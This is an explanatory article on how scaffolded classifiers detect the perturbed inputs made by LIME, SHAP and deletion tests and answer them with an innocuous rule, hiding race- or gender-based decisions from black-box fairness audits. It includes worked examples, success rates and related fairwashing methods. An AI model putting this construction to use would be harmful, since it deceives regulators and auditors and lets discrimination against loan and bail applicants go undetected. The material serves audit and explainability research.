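# Classifiers that detect perturbed inputs to hide bias from LIME, SHAP and deletion tests

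## Explaining and testing a model by changing its inputs

LIME, SHAP and deletion tests are methods for finding out which features of its input a machine-learning model relies on. They involve changing or removing some features of a real case, running the altered case (a perturbed input) through the model and recording how far the output moves. LIME and SHAP use the outputs on many perturbed inputs to produce a feature attribution, a list of numbers that measure how much each feature contributed to one prediction. A deletion test checks an attribution by removing the features ranked highest and measuring the change in the output. These methods are attractive for audits because they don't require access to the model's internals. But perturbed inputs often look unlike real ones, so a developer can hide bias from these methods by building a scaffolded classifier, a model that applies a biased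 rule to real cases and an innocuous rule to perturbed ones.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes an organisation that wants to use a classifier for bail, parole or credit decisions. The organisation has to let customers and regulators query the classifier, but they cannot see its internals. They can only do a black-box audit, in which the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. The auditor wants to know whether the results depend on a protected feature, an attribute such as race or gender that should not affect the decision. The organisation knows that if they do, the regulator will probably refuse approval.

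In the United States, a creditor that turns down an application must tell the applicant the "principal reasons", under the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces what this requires of an algorithmic explanation. The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A rule change in 2026 removed the regulation's effects test, under which a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful because of its results, but kept the notices and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. The notice requirement was originally intended partly as a deterrent, on the theory that a creditor who must explain a decision is less likely to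 discriminate. It does not deter a creditor who can give an innocuous reason for a decision based on race.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). A complex model may follow no simple formula overall, but a simple formula may approximate it well enough near a particular case, and a person can read that formula.

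Take one refused loan applicant, x. LIME first makes a large number of altered copies of x. For tabular data, the kind that lenders and courts hold, it does this by adding random noise to each feature independently, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 after rescaling the features to a common scale. (For text it drops words, and for images it greys out patches.) It then runs every copy through the model and keeps the outputs. Each copy receives a weight that shrinks with its distance from x. Finally LIME fits a linear formula to the outputs, letting the heavily weighted copies count for most, and the coefficients of that formula are the attribution. Writing m for the model and g for the linear formula, LIME looks for the g that minimises

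L(m, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(m, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (m(z) − g(z))²

The sum runs over the altered copies z. The weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a distance and σ is a width that the user sets. Ω(g) is a penalty on the complexity of g. In practice, it is a cap on how many features may have non-zero coefficients, which keeps the explanation short.

This works on models that nobody has designed to defeat it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. In an example closer to an audit, Slack and colleagues built a classifier that judged criminal defendants by race alone. For one defendant, LIME correctly gave race a coefficient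 of −0.42 and every other feature zero.

LIME can also report how well its linear formula matches the model, but it computes this on the same altered copies. A close match shows that g imitates m on perturbed inputs near x. It provides no separate evidence of how m treats real applicants who resemble x.

### Kernel SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the features as the players and the model's output for one case as the winnings.

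To apply the rule one needs the output of a partial team, meaning the prediction when the model "knows" only some features. Most models cannot run with gaps in the input. SHAP therefore keeps a chosen set S of features (a coalition) at the values they have in x and fills in the rest from a background set, a small collection of reference records. In Slack and colleagues' experiments these were ten cluster centres, each the average of a group of similar training records. Call the average output over these fillings v(S). With no features kept, v is the average prediction for the background set, and with all of them kept it is simply m(x). The attribution of feature i, out of d features in all, is

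φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that lacks i. The factorials do something simple. They average the effect of adding feature i over all the orders in which one could switch features from background values to the applicant's own.

In a hypothetical example, a lender's model predicts the probability of default from gender and income alone. The applicant is a woman with a low income, and the background set contains one record, a man with a high income.

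| Features kept from the applicant | Input to the model | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | man, high income | 0.30 |
| gender | woman, high income | 0.50 |
| income | man, low income | 0.40 |
| both | woman, low income | 0.80 |

Switching gender raises the output by 0.20 if it is switched before income and by 0.40 if it is switched after, so gender's attribution is the average, 0.30. Switching income raises the output by 0.10 if it is switched first and by 0.30 if it is switched second, so income's attribution is 0.20. The two attributions add up to 0.50, the difference between the applicant's output of 0.80 and the background's 0.30.

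As in that last equality, the attributions always add up to the prediction minus the background average, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. Shapley values therefore explain a difference, which *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) describes as the one between a single prediction and the global average prediction. LIME's hand-chosen weights don't guarantee local accuracy.

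Local accuracy fixes only the sum of the attributions. How that sum is divided between gender and income depends on the two middle rows of the table, which combine values from the applicant and the background. If the model had returned 0.30 for the woman with a high income and 0.80 for the man with a low one, gender's attribution would be zero and income's would be 0.50, even though the outputs for the actual applicant and the reference record would be the same as before.

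The number of coalitions doubles with each feature, from 128 for seven features to about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Kernel SHAP, the version that works on any model, gets round this with regression. Lundberg and Lee proved that a weighted linear fit of the LIME kind recovers the Shapley values exactly if a coalition S has the weight

π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. Very small and very large coalitions matter most. With seven features, a coalition of one or of six has weight 1/7, and a coalition of three or four has weight 1/70. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, which is how the regression enforces local accuracy. When there are too many coalitions to try them all, Kernel SHAP samples some of them and fits the regression to those.

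Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure for writing refusal notices that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed and the bank later applied to patent. It groups related features into factors, uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the refused applicant and one approved reference profile, as in the table above, and names the factors with the largest shares as the principal reasons. Such an attribution could therefore become the legally required explanation of a decision.

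### Deletion tests

For a complex model, there is no known correct attribution to compare against, so researchers usually use deletion tests instead. If an attribution ranks three features highest, removing those three should change the output a lot, and removing the others should change it little.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for models that process text, defined two scores that have become standard. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives the class it predicts for x, and let r be the words that the explanation selects.

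Comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

Sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Say a model is 90% confident that a review is negative. Without the highlighted words its confidence falls to 35%, and with only those words it is 85%. Comprehensiveness is the first drop in confidence, 0.55, and sufficiency is the second, 0.05. A faithful explanation, one that reflects what the model used, should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident without the highlighted words, which counts against the explanation. However, *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) defines sufficiency with the opposite sign, so that higher is better.

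An attribution ranks features but doesn't separate important ones from unimportant ones, so the tester has to choose how many to delete. DeYoung and colleagues also offer a version that averages over several cutoffs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%. They compare the results with random rankings because a score means little by itself. On film reviews, LIME's ranking had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.058 for a random ranking.

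For tables of numbers, removing a feature is awkward, and the common scores shake it instead. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, an open-source toolkit for comparing explanation methods, implement a pair of them. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) adds a little Gaussian noise to the k features that the attribution ranks highest and holds the others still. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) does the reverse. Both are averages over many noisy copies x′:

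PGI = E |m(x) − m(x′)|, with noise on the top k features only

PGU = E |m(x) − m(x′)|, with noise on all the other features only

An attribution scores better when its PGI is high and its PGU is low. To avoid picking one k, Agarwal and colleagues compute each score for every k and report the area under the resulting curve.

These scores can contradict one another even when everyone is honest. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a small model that has four yes-or-no features and outputs 20 for the input being explained. One explanation picks features 2 and 3, and another picks 3 and 4. The first scores better on sufficiency (13 against 14, where lower is better), while the second scores better on comprehensiveness (19 against 15, where higher is better). Both measurements are correct, but they test different properties, and "faithful" is used for both. The features an output depends on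 may not be enough to support that output by themselves.

In an audit, a good deletion score for a LIME or SHAP explanation is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. The explainer and the test both change inputs and observe outputs, so anything that corrupts the outputs on perturbed inputs can corrupt both. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) points out that, with a suitable choice of perturbation, PGI can be made to reproduce LIME or SHAP exactly, and that explainer then gets a perfect score.

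### The three datasets

Most of the experiments on hidden bias use the same three public datasets. One is COMPAS, named after a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. The dataset comes from the news organisation ProPublica, which obtained the scores for Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* covers 6,172 defendants in its main analysis, a little over half of them black. It reports that among people who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants had been rated higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants.

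The German Credit dataset contains records of 1,000 loan applicants, each marked as a good or bad credit risk. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) lists 20 features, including the applicant's savings, employment and the purpose of the loan. Sex appears only combined with marital status (for example, "female: single"), so researchers who use gender as the protected feature have to extract it first.

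Communities and Crime describes 1,994 places in the United States, not individual people. Each place is labeled by whether its violent crime rate is above the median. The protected feature is the white share of the population, which ranges from under 3% to over 99%.

### Why perturbed inputs look unlike real ones

*Better Sampling in Explanation Methods Can Prevent Dieselgate-like Deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) gives a simple example with two features, the size of a house and its price. To explain a prediction about a large house, SHAP keeps the size and fills in the price from the background set. Some background houses are small and cheap, so the model receives large houses priced like small ones, which hardly exist in the market. An input like this is off-distribution (some papers say off-manifold), meaning that it is very unlikely to occur when people use the model on real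 cases.

The fault comes from an approximation that Lundberg and Lee state openly. Their definition of SHAP fills the gaps with values that are plausible given the features kept, which for a large house would mean high prices. Estimating those conditional values is hard, so Kernel SHAP commonly assumes that the features are independent and draws the missing ones without regard to the ones kept. This does no harm when the features are independent, but in records about people they seldom are. Age is correlated with length of criminal record, for example, and income with savings. The background set can add another problem, since a cluster centre is an average of several records and may not be a possible record itself.

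LIME has the same weakness in a cruder form. It adds noise to each feature separately, which breaks up the relations between features and can produce values that no record contains. In the version Slack and colleagues used, every feature receives noise, so a count of previous offences may become a fraction or a negative number, and a yes-or-no entry may become a value between yes and no.

The distance weights discount the stranger copies only mildly. With noise of variance 1 on each of d features, the average squared distance from the original is d. At the default width of 0.75√d, the formula above gives a copy at that distance a weight of about 0.17, however many features there are. With dozens of features, few copies lie much closer than this, because the noise adds up across features. LIME's neighbourhood is meant to be local, but a typical copy in it differs from the applicant in every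 column at once.

Deletion tests vary in how realistic their changed inputs are. Removing half the words from a film review leaves text that a person wouldn't write. The small noise added in PGI and PGU keeps the input closer to the original, but it still turns a 24-month loan into one of 24.13 months.

Slack and colleagues pooled the real COMPAS records with LIME-style perturbations of them and applied principal component analysis, which compresses many columns into the few directions along which the data vary most. In the resulting two-dimensional plot, the perturbed points spread well away from the real ones. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja found the same in a similar plot of part of the dataset. Such a plot is a crude test, because points that overlap in it could still differ in the directions that the compression discarded. But here the real and perturbed points separate even in two dimensions,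 and a classifier trained on all the columns has more information with which to tell them apart.

An unrealistic input need not mislead anyone if the model applies the same rule to it as to real inputs. But a model's good behaviour on real cases barely constrains its behaviour elsewhere. Rawal and colleagues discuss groups of models that make similar predictions on real data but diverge away from it, so LIME or SHAP may explain them differently even though an applicant could never tell them apart. In ordinary training, the outputs on unrealistic inputs are a by-product that nobody pays much attention to, but a developer who wants to hide bias can choose them.

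## How a model can recognise perturbed inputs and answer them differently

A scaffolded classifier has three parts. The biased rule f is the one the developer wants to use on real people, the innocuous rule ψ ignores the protected feature, and the perturbation detector chooses between them. In the notation of Slack and colleagues, the whole model e is

e(x) = f(x) if the detector judges x to be real

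e(x) = ψ(x) otherwise

The formula applies f whenever x comes from the distribution of real cases, but a detector can only estimate whether it does. If the detector misclassifies a real applicant as a perturbed input, the applicant gets the innocuous answer and the model discriminates less than its developer wanted. Such errors lower the model's fidelity, the share of real inputs on which e gives the same answer as f. If the detector misclassifies a perturbed input as real, a biased answer enters the explanation.

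Slack and colleagues made f as crude as possible, so that it decided by race alone on COMPAS and by gender alone on German Credit. For the innocuous rule ψ on COMPAS and on Communities and Crime, they added a made-up yes-or-no column uncorrelated with race, and ψ returned its value. In another version they added two such columns, and ψ answered yes when exactly one of them was yes. On German Credit, ψ used an existing column, the loan rate as a percentage of income. A dishonest lender would probably do the same, because it gives refused applicants an ordinary-sounding reason. The definition doesn't require any of these choices. The biased model f could be large and its bias subtle, and ψ could be a respectable credit model trained without the protected feature.

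The detector was an off-the-shelf classifier that learned to separate real records from perturbed copies of them. A copy that matched a real record counted as real. This matters for SHAP because it mixes two records, and the result sometimes looks like a third.

### The provider and the auditor

Slack and colleagues assume that the model's provider has a sample of the kind of data the model will run on. This is a weak assumption, since any lender has records of past applicants. They also assume that the provider expects a perturbation-based explainer. The detector is trained on examples of perturbed inputs, so the provider needs a fair idea of how the auditor will produce them. LIME's noisy copies look different from SHAP's mixtures, and a detector trained on one may miss the other.

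In a black-box audit, the auditor cannot inspect the code, where a switch between two rules might be easy to find. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021), a shorter account of the same construction, describes an auditor who looks for bias by checking whether the protected feature ranks high in the attributions. The provider therefore only has to keep that feature away from the top of the ranking.

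The scaffolded classifier is one fixed function that returns the same output for the same input whether a customer or a regulator sends it, so the provider does not need to know who is asking. An auditor who checked whether the audited model was the one in use would find that it was. An auditor who sends a real applicant's record also gets the biased answer.

The discrimination is visible in the model's outputs on real cases, but an auditor may still need explanations to establish what causes it. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit of this kind. The auditor gets the model's outputs for a company's whole dataset and finds that one group does worse than another. The company replies that the gap doesn't prove that the model uses the protected feature, because the groups may differ in other ways that are acceptable grounds for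 a decision. In the paper's toy example, a company hires people to carry heavy objects, based on height and muscle mass, so any accurate model will favour men. The auditor then computes Shapley values to see how much of the gap comes from sex. If sex gets a small attribution, the company can argue that it should be allowed to use the model. A scaffolded classifier would let a company make the same argument even when the model's decisions on real cases depend only on sex.

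### Why LIME describes the innocuous rule

Let D(z) be 1 if the detector judges an input z to be real and 0 if it does not. The definition of e then fits on one line:

e(z) = ψ(z) + D(z) · [f(z) − ψ(z)]

LIME's coefficients are weighted sums of the model's outputs on the altered copies (leaving aside the optional step that limits how many features may appear). The multipliers in those sums depend on where the copies lie and how far they are from the applicant, but not on the model. It follows that if a model is the sum of two functions, its explanation is the sum of their two explanations. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, prove this for LIME's default treatment of tables, when the number of copies is large. That default first sorts each feature into four ranges, whereas Slack and colleagues switched the sorting off, but the algebra is the same for any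 weighted least-squares fit. So

LIME's attribution for e = its attribution for ψ + its attribution for D · (f − ψ)

The last function is zero at every copy that the detector catches. If the detector catches them all, the biased rule can affect the explanation only through the applicant's own record. According to LIME's documentation, that record is the first row of the data LIME fits the formula to, so the fit includes one real case.

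The applicant's own record has little effect on the attribution because it is only one of the 5,000 rows LIME uses by default. It has a weight of 1 and a typical perturbed copy has a weight of about 0.17, so the copies together outweigh it by roughly 850 to 1. When the noise centres on the applicant, the record also lies in the middle of the copies. There it can shift the fitted formula up or down but can hardly change its slopes, and the attribution consists entirely of those slopes.

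Garreau and von Luxburg also prove that a feature the model never uses gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. This normally reassuring property produces the deception here, because ψ never uses race and LIME therefore reports that race has no effect. For the defendant whose race coefficient was −0.42 under f alone, LIME's explanation of the scaffolded classifier gave race 0.0 and the made-up column 0.42. LIME fitted its formula correctly both times, but the second formula described ψ, which played no part in the decision about that defendant.

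They also prove that if two models differ by only a small amount everywhere in the region from which LIME draws its copies, their explanations differ by only a small amount too. The scaffolded classifier and the biased rule agree on real cases, but real cases take up very little of that region, and in the rest of it the two can give opposite answers. An auditor therefore can't rely on this result to ensure that the two explanations are similar.

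### A worked example with SHAP

SHAP builds its perturbed inputs from parts of real records, and a detector can classify some of them as real. For example, a hypothetical lender's data contain three yes-or-no features, coded 1 and 0. R is the protected feature, N records whether the applicant owns a home, and K records whether they pay property tax. N and K are equal in all the real data. The biased rule outputs R, the innocuous rule outputs N, and the detector classifies an input as real whenever N equals K.

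The applicant is (1, 1, 1), in the order R, N, K, and the background set holds a single reference record, (0, 0, 0). If the lender used f openly, SHAP would give R an attribution of 1 and the other two features 0. With the scaffolded classifier, the eight coalitions give these outputs:

| Features kept from the applicant | Input (R, N, K) | Detector's judgement | Rule applied | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
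| none | (0, 0, 0) | real | f | 0 |
| R | (1, 0, 0) | real | f | 1 |
| N | (0, 1, 0) | perturbed | ψ | 1 |
| K | (0, 0, 1) | perturbed | ψ | 0 |
| R, N | (1, 1, 0) | perturbed | ψ | 1 |
| R, K | (1, 0, 1) | perturbed | ψ | 0 |
| N, K | (0, 1, 1) | real | f | 0 |
| R, N, K | (1, 1, 1) | real | f | 1 |

Each attribution is again an average over the orders of switching. Switching R raises the output from 0 to 1 if R goes first or last, and has no effect if R goes in the middle. Each position accounts for a third of the orders, so R's attribution is 2/3. The same is true of N. Switching K has no effect if K goes first or last, but in the middle it lowers the output from 1 to 0 because it changes which rule answers. If R went first, switching K makes N and K disagree, so the innocuous rule answers 0. If N went first, switching K makes N and K agree again, so the biased rule answers 0. K's attribution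 is therefore −1/3. The three attributions add up to 1, as local accuracy requires.

The scaffolding has cut R's share from 1 to 2/3 and raised N's to the same level, but R is still tied for the largest share. The inputs that reveal R's influence are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Both mix two people's records, but each takes N and K from the same person, so the detector does not flag them. Changing only R turns the reference record into the first input and the second input into the applicant's record. Both changes are fair comparisons under the biased rule, and together they account for all of R's 2/3.

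K's attribution is odd in another way, since neither rule uses K. The scaffolded classifier depends on K only because its detector does.

If the detector had more columns to use and also detected these two mixtures, the innocuous rule would output 0 for (1, 0, 0) and 1 for (0, 1, 1). All eight outputs in the table would then equal N. SHAP would give N an attribution of 1 and R an attribution of 0, completely hiding the model's use of R.

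### What is left when the detector catches every mixture

That complete success took some luck as well as a better detector. The two rules happened to give the same output for the applicant (1) and for the reference record (0). SHAP always includes these two inputs, and when they are real records the model applies the biased rule to them, however good the detector is. If the rules disagreed on these inputs, the disagreement would show up in the attributions.

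Let e be a classifier that returns the output of a biased model f when its detector classifies an input as real, and the output of a harmless model ψ otherwise. Suppose SHAP's background set contains one reference record b, which differs from the applicant x in all M features. Suppose also that the detector classifies x and b as real and every mixture of them as perturbed. Then e gives the same output as ψ for every coalition except the empty one, where the input is b and e returns f(b), and the full one, where the input is x and e returns f(x).

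Shapley values are additive in the same way as LIME's coefficients, a property that Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, list among the axioms that define them. The attributions under e are therefore the attributions under ψ plus the attributions of a correction, which equals f(b) − ψ(b) for the empty coalition, f(x) − ψ(x) for the full one, and zero for all the others. Follow the correction along any order of switching. The feature that goes first takes it from f(b) − ψ(b) to zero, the features in the middle leave it at zero, and the feature that goes last takes it from zero to f(x) − ψ(x). Every feature goes first in 1/M of the orders and last in 1/M of them. So for each feature i,

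attribution of i under e = attribution of i under ψ + [(f(x) − ψ(x)) − (f(b) − ψ(b))] / M

The added term is a residue of the biased rule, and it is the same for every feature. As an illustration, take ten features and an innocuous rule that uses only one of them. The biased rule says 1 for the applicant and 0 for the reference. What SHAP reports then depends on how the innocuous rule treats the same two records:

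| ψ(x) − ψ(b) | Feature that ψ uses | Protected feature | Each of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| −1 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The attributions in each row add up to 1. The protected feature gets a share only when the two rules disagree, and then every feature unrelated to either rule also gets a small share, as it does. The attributions show that the innocuous rule can't account for the gap between the two outputs, but they don't show which feature does.

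A scaffolded classifier hides bias less completely from SHAP than from LIME, largely because Kernel SHAP forces its attributions to add up to e(x) − e(b). When x and b are both real records, this is the difference between the biased rule's outputs for them. The mixtures of the two records contain no evidence about what caused that difference, so the Shapley formula divides the unexplained part equally. LIME's formula doesn't have to match the applicant's actual output, and it usually won't, because it also has to fit thousands of other points.

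Slack and colleagues say race sometimes stayed at the top of SHAP's ranking because of local accuracy. The residue formula only partly supports this explanation. Local accuracy can raise race's attribution above zero, but in the ideal case it raises every other feature's by the same amount, so race can tie for first place but not rank first alone. For race to rank first alone, something else is needed, most obviously mixtures that the detector fails to recognise as perturbed, like (1, 0, 0) in the example.

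The version with two made-up columns probably made the bias harder to hide. If the applicant has a 1 in both columns and the reference has a 0 in both, the innocuous rule ψ gives the same answer for both records. Starting from the reference, switching the first column changes ψ from no to yes, and switching the second changes it back. Reversing the order swaps the two columns' effects, so each column's average attribution under ψ is zero. Neither column then gets any attribution from ψ that could outrank race, and even a slight leak of the biased rule through the detector could put race first. The effects can't cancel this way with a single column, because it gets the whole of ψ's gap whenever the applicant and the reference differ in it.

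Actual background sets differ from the ideal case. A feature that has the same value for the applicant and the reference gets no attribution, since switching it changes nothing, so M should count only the features that differ. This slightly favours the auditor. A rule based on race gives different answers only when the applicant and the reference differ in race, so race always gets a share of the residue that comes from f, while other features sometimes get none. A reference made by averaging several records, like the cluster centres that Slack and colleagues used, favours the provider. If the detector classifies the reference itself as perturbed, e applies ψ to it, the term for b drops out of the formula, and the residue is [f(x) − ψ(x)] / M. The scaffolding then hides race completely whenever f and ψ give the applicant the same answer.

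Merrick and Taly prove that when SHAP uses several references, it reports the average of the attributions for each reference. They also show that positive and negative attributions can cancel out in this average. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals, out of a prediction of 210, even though it had the largest attribution of any feature in more than 60% of the comparisons with single references. A residue can cancel in the same way, because its sign depends on how the two rules treat each reference.

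### Other ways of manipulating explanations

Scaffolding is easy to confuse with several other ways researchers have found to make a biased model look fair. Popoola and Sheppard's survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), groups most of these methods together as evidence that after-the-fact explanations cannot certify fairness. But the methods tamper with different things, so a precaution against one may be useless against another.

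Slack and colleagues call their scaffolded classifier an "adversarial classifier", which makes it easy to confuse with work on adversarial examples. Adversarial examples are inputs that somebody has altered very slightly so that a trained model misclassifies them. Usually the attacker is an outsider and the model was not built to deceive. Later work used the same kind of tiny alteration to change a model's explanation without changing its classification. With a scaffolded classifier, the model's owner is the deceiver, and the auditor supplies the altered inputs in good faith. These alterations are often large.

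A company can also keep its biased model and show the auditor a different one. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that searches for short lists of if-then rules that mostly agree with a black-box model but treat the two groups more equally. The company presents one of these lists as the explanation of its model. A follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), found that such lists also worked for people whose decisions they were not built to explain. This trick only works if the auditor accepts the company's explanation. It can't fool an auditor who runs LIME independently, but a scaffolded classifier can, because it corrupts the answers that the auditor's own tools collect.

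Some explanation methods use the model's gradient, which is its slope at the applicant's own record, and need no distant perturbed inputs. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, show that a developer can manipulate these methods too. In their example, a bank scores applicants by 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, and the slopes reveal the discrimination. The bank then introduces a third feature, taxes, which is always 0.4 times income, and adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score. This term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But the slopes are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so gender looks negligible.

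This exploits the same freedom as scaffolding, because the bank has changed the model only where no real applicant can be. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) treats that freedom as one weakness shared by gradient methods, LIME and Shapley values. Unlike a scaffolded model, however, the bank's model is a single formula with a term that is zero on real data, and it has no detector or second rule. Anders and colleagues' theorem covers three methods that depend on gradients or on the internal weights of a neural network, and it assumes that real data have far fewer dimensions than the model has inputs. Their paper also proposes a modification that makes such explanations much harder to manipulate. Popoola and Sheppard therefore overstate the result when they describe it as proof that no axiomatic after-the-fact method can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones.

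Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, get a similar effect by retraining a finished neural network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the protected feature at each training record. The retrained network apparently still used the feature, since it was more accurate than a network trained with that feature held constant. This is possible because its output can be flat around "male" and flat around "female" but still change between them, where no record lies. The protected feature also fell in the LIME and SHAP rankings, although the penalty used neither method. The retrained network doesn't sort inputs into real and perturbed, so a search for a detector would find nothing.

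Finally, a company can leave the model unchanged and choose the data used to explain it. In the audit that Laberge and colleagues describe, the company supplies the sample of records that SHAP uses as its background set. SHAP averages over these records, so the company can favour those that give the protected feature a small attribution. It can also keep the model's outputs on the sample close enough to its outputs on the full data to pass the auditor's statistical tests. On COMPAS, this typically cut the attribution of race by about 90%, and the tests consistently failed to detect the manipulation. An auditor can prevent this by drawing the background records independently. That helps much less against a scaffolded classifier, because SHAP still mixes the auditor's records with the applicant's, and the detector can recognise the mixtures.

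## How well the deception worked against LIME and SHAP

Slack and colleagues used the same procedure on COMPAS, German Credit and Communities and Crime. They set aside a random tenth of the records for testing and built the scaffolded classifier from the rest. Its detector was a random forest of 100 decision trees that classified each input as real or perturbed, and its biased rule used only the protected feature. They ran LIME or Kernel SHAP on every test record and counted how often each feature ranked first, second or third.

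When the biased rule ran openly, both explainers put the protected feature first. The table gives the share of test records for which the scaffolding changed that:

| Dataset | LIME, one innocuous feature | SHAP, one innocuous feature | SHAP, two innocuous features |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | not tested |

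The LIME column shows how many records had the innocuous feature ranked first, and the SHAP columns show how many no longer had the protected feature ranked first. LIME did no better when the attack used two innocuous features. The two made-up features ranked in the top two for nearly every record, and race came third about as often as features that neither rule used. In their shorter 2021 account, Slack and colleagues again report 100% for LIME on COMPAS with one or two innocuous features.

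The 2020 paper's introduction says that neither explainer flagged the protected feature as important for any test case, but with two innocuous features SHAP still ranked race first for a third of the COMPAS defendants. Even the 84% protects a dishonest provider less than it seems to, because auditors seldom stop at one explanation. If race ranks first for 16% of defendants, an auditor who reads 20 explanations chosen at random has a 97% chance of seeing it ranked first at least once.

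Counting how often the protected feature ranks first also doesn't show how much attribution it keeps. For the COMPAS defendant, the LIME coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0.0. In the paper's SHAP example, the attribution to race shrank considerably but did not vanish. An auditor who treats any sizeable attribution to race as a warning would catch more cases than one who checks only the top-ranked feature.

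The test sets contained only about 617 defendants, 199 places and 100 loan applicants. Sampling error alone could shift the 85% on German Credit by roughly seven points either way, so its difference from the 84% on COMPAS is not meaningful. However, the difference between LIME and SHAP on COMPAS is far too large to be due to chance.

### What the deception cost the provider

The classifiers built to fool LIME had a fidelity of 100% on all three datasets, meaning they always matched the biased classifier's predictions on real inputs. The ones built to fool SHAP had a fidelity of 91% on COMPAS, 80% on German Credit and 75% on Communities and Crime.

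The detector must have mistaken real records for perturbed ones more often than those figures suggest, because the two rules sometimes agree by chance. If the made-up column contains a yes for half the records, whatever their race, a real record wrongly sent to the innocuous rule still gets the biased rule's answer half the time. On that assumption, a fidelity of 91% means that the detector mistook about 18% of the real COMPAS records for perturbed ones, and a fidelity of 75% means that it did so for about half the real records in Communities and Crime.

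If the mistakes fall evenly on both groups, the COMPAS model gives the unfavourable answer to 91% of one group and 9% of the other, instead of 100% and 0%. For Communities and Crime, the split is 75% and 25%. A regulator would still call either split gross discrimination. But for a provider who wanted the biased rule for commercial reasons, a quarter of the decisions on Communities and Crime would not follow that rule.

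Hiding bias from SHAP lowers fidelity because some of SHAP's mixtures look like real people, so a detector that catches them also flags some real records. LIME's noisy copies are so unusual that the detector can reject them all without flagging any real ones. The results fit this trade-off between concealment and fidelity. Fidelity was lowest on Communities and Crime, where SHAP never ranked race first when the attack used one innocuous feature. It was highest on COMPAS, where the concealment was less complete. However, three datasets are too few to establish a pattern.

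*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) reports that SHAP is easier to defend than LIME because SHAP's perturbations are more realistic.

### How accurate the detector has to be

Slack and colleagues also trained many detectors of varying quality on COMPAS and recorded how often race still ranked first. They measured quality by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged inputs that really are perturbed) with recall (the share of perturbed inputs that the detector flags):

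F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1. A poor detector did not fool LIME, which still ranked race as the most important feature. Once the score passed about 0.8, race lost first place in almost all of LIME's explanations. The deception began to work against SHAP at a score of only about 0.45, but it improved slowly as the score rose, and hiding race completely required a very accurate detector. These thresholds are approximate because they come from smoothed curves through scattered points.

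The sharp change for LIME follows from the way its attributions add up. Suppose the detector misses a fraction q of the altered copies, at random. On average, LIME's attribution for the scaffolded classifier is then

q · (attribution for the biased rule) + (1 − q) · (attribution for the innocuous rule)

In the COMPAS example, race's coefficient under the biased rule is as large as the made-up column's under the innocuous rule, so LIME ranks race first if the detector misses more than half the perturbed copies and second if it misses fewer. LIME averages over thousands of copies, so chance has little effect, and the ranking changes at about the same miss rate for nearly every defendant. With no false alarms, missing half the copies corresponds to an F1 score of 0.67. The actual threshold was higher, probably because a detector's misses aren't random. It is likely to miss the copies most like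 the defendant, which LIME weights most heavily.

SHAP has no such tipping point common to all defendants. Its weights favour very small and very large coalitions, so a few mixtures determine much of the attribution, and whether the detector catches them varies by defendant. A mediocre detector may catch the ones that matter for some defendants. But the mixtures that count most differ from a real record in a single feature and can be very hard to recognise, which would explain why the last traces of race are so hard to remove.

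Deceiving LIME requires a detector with a higher score than deceiving SHAP does, but LIME is still easier to deceive. Every perturbed copy LIME creates has noise in every column, so a high-scoring detector is easy to build.

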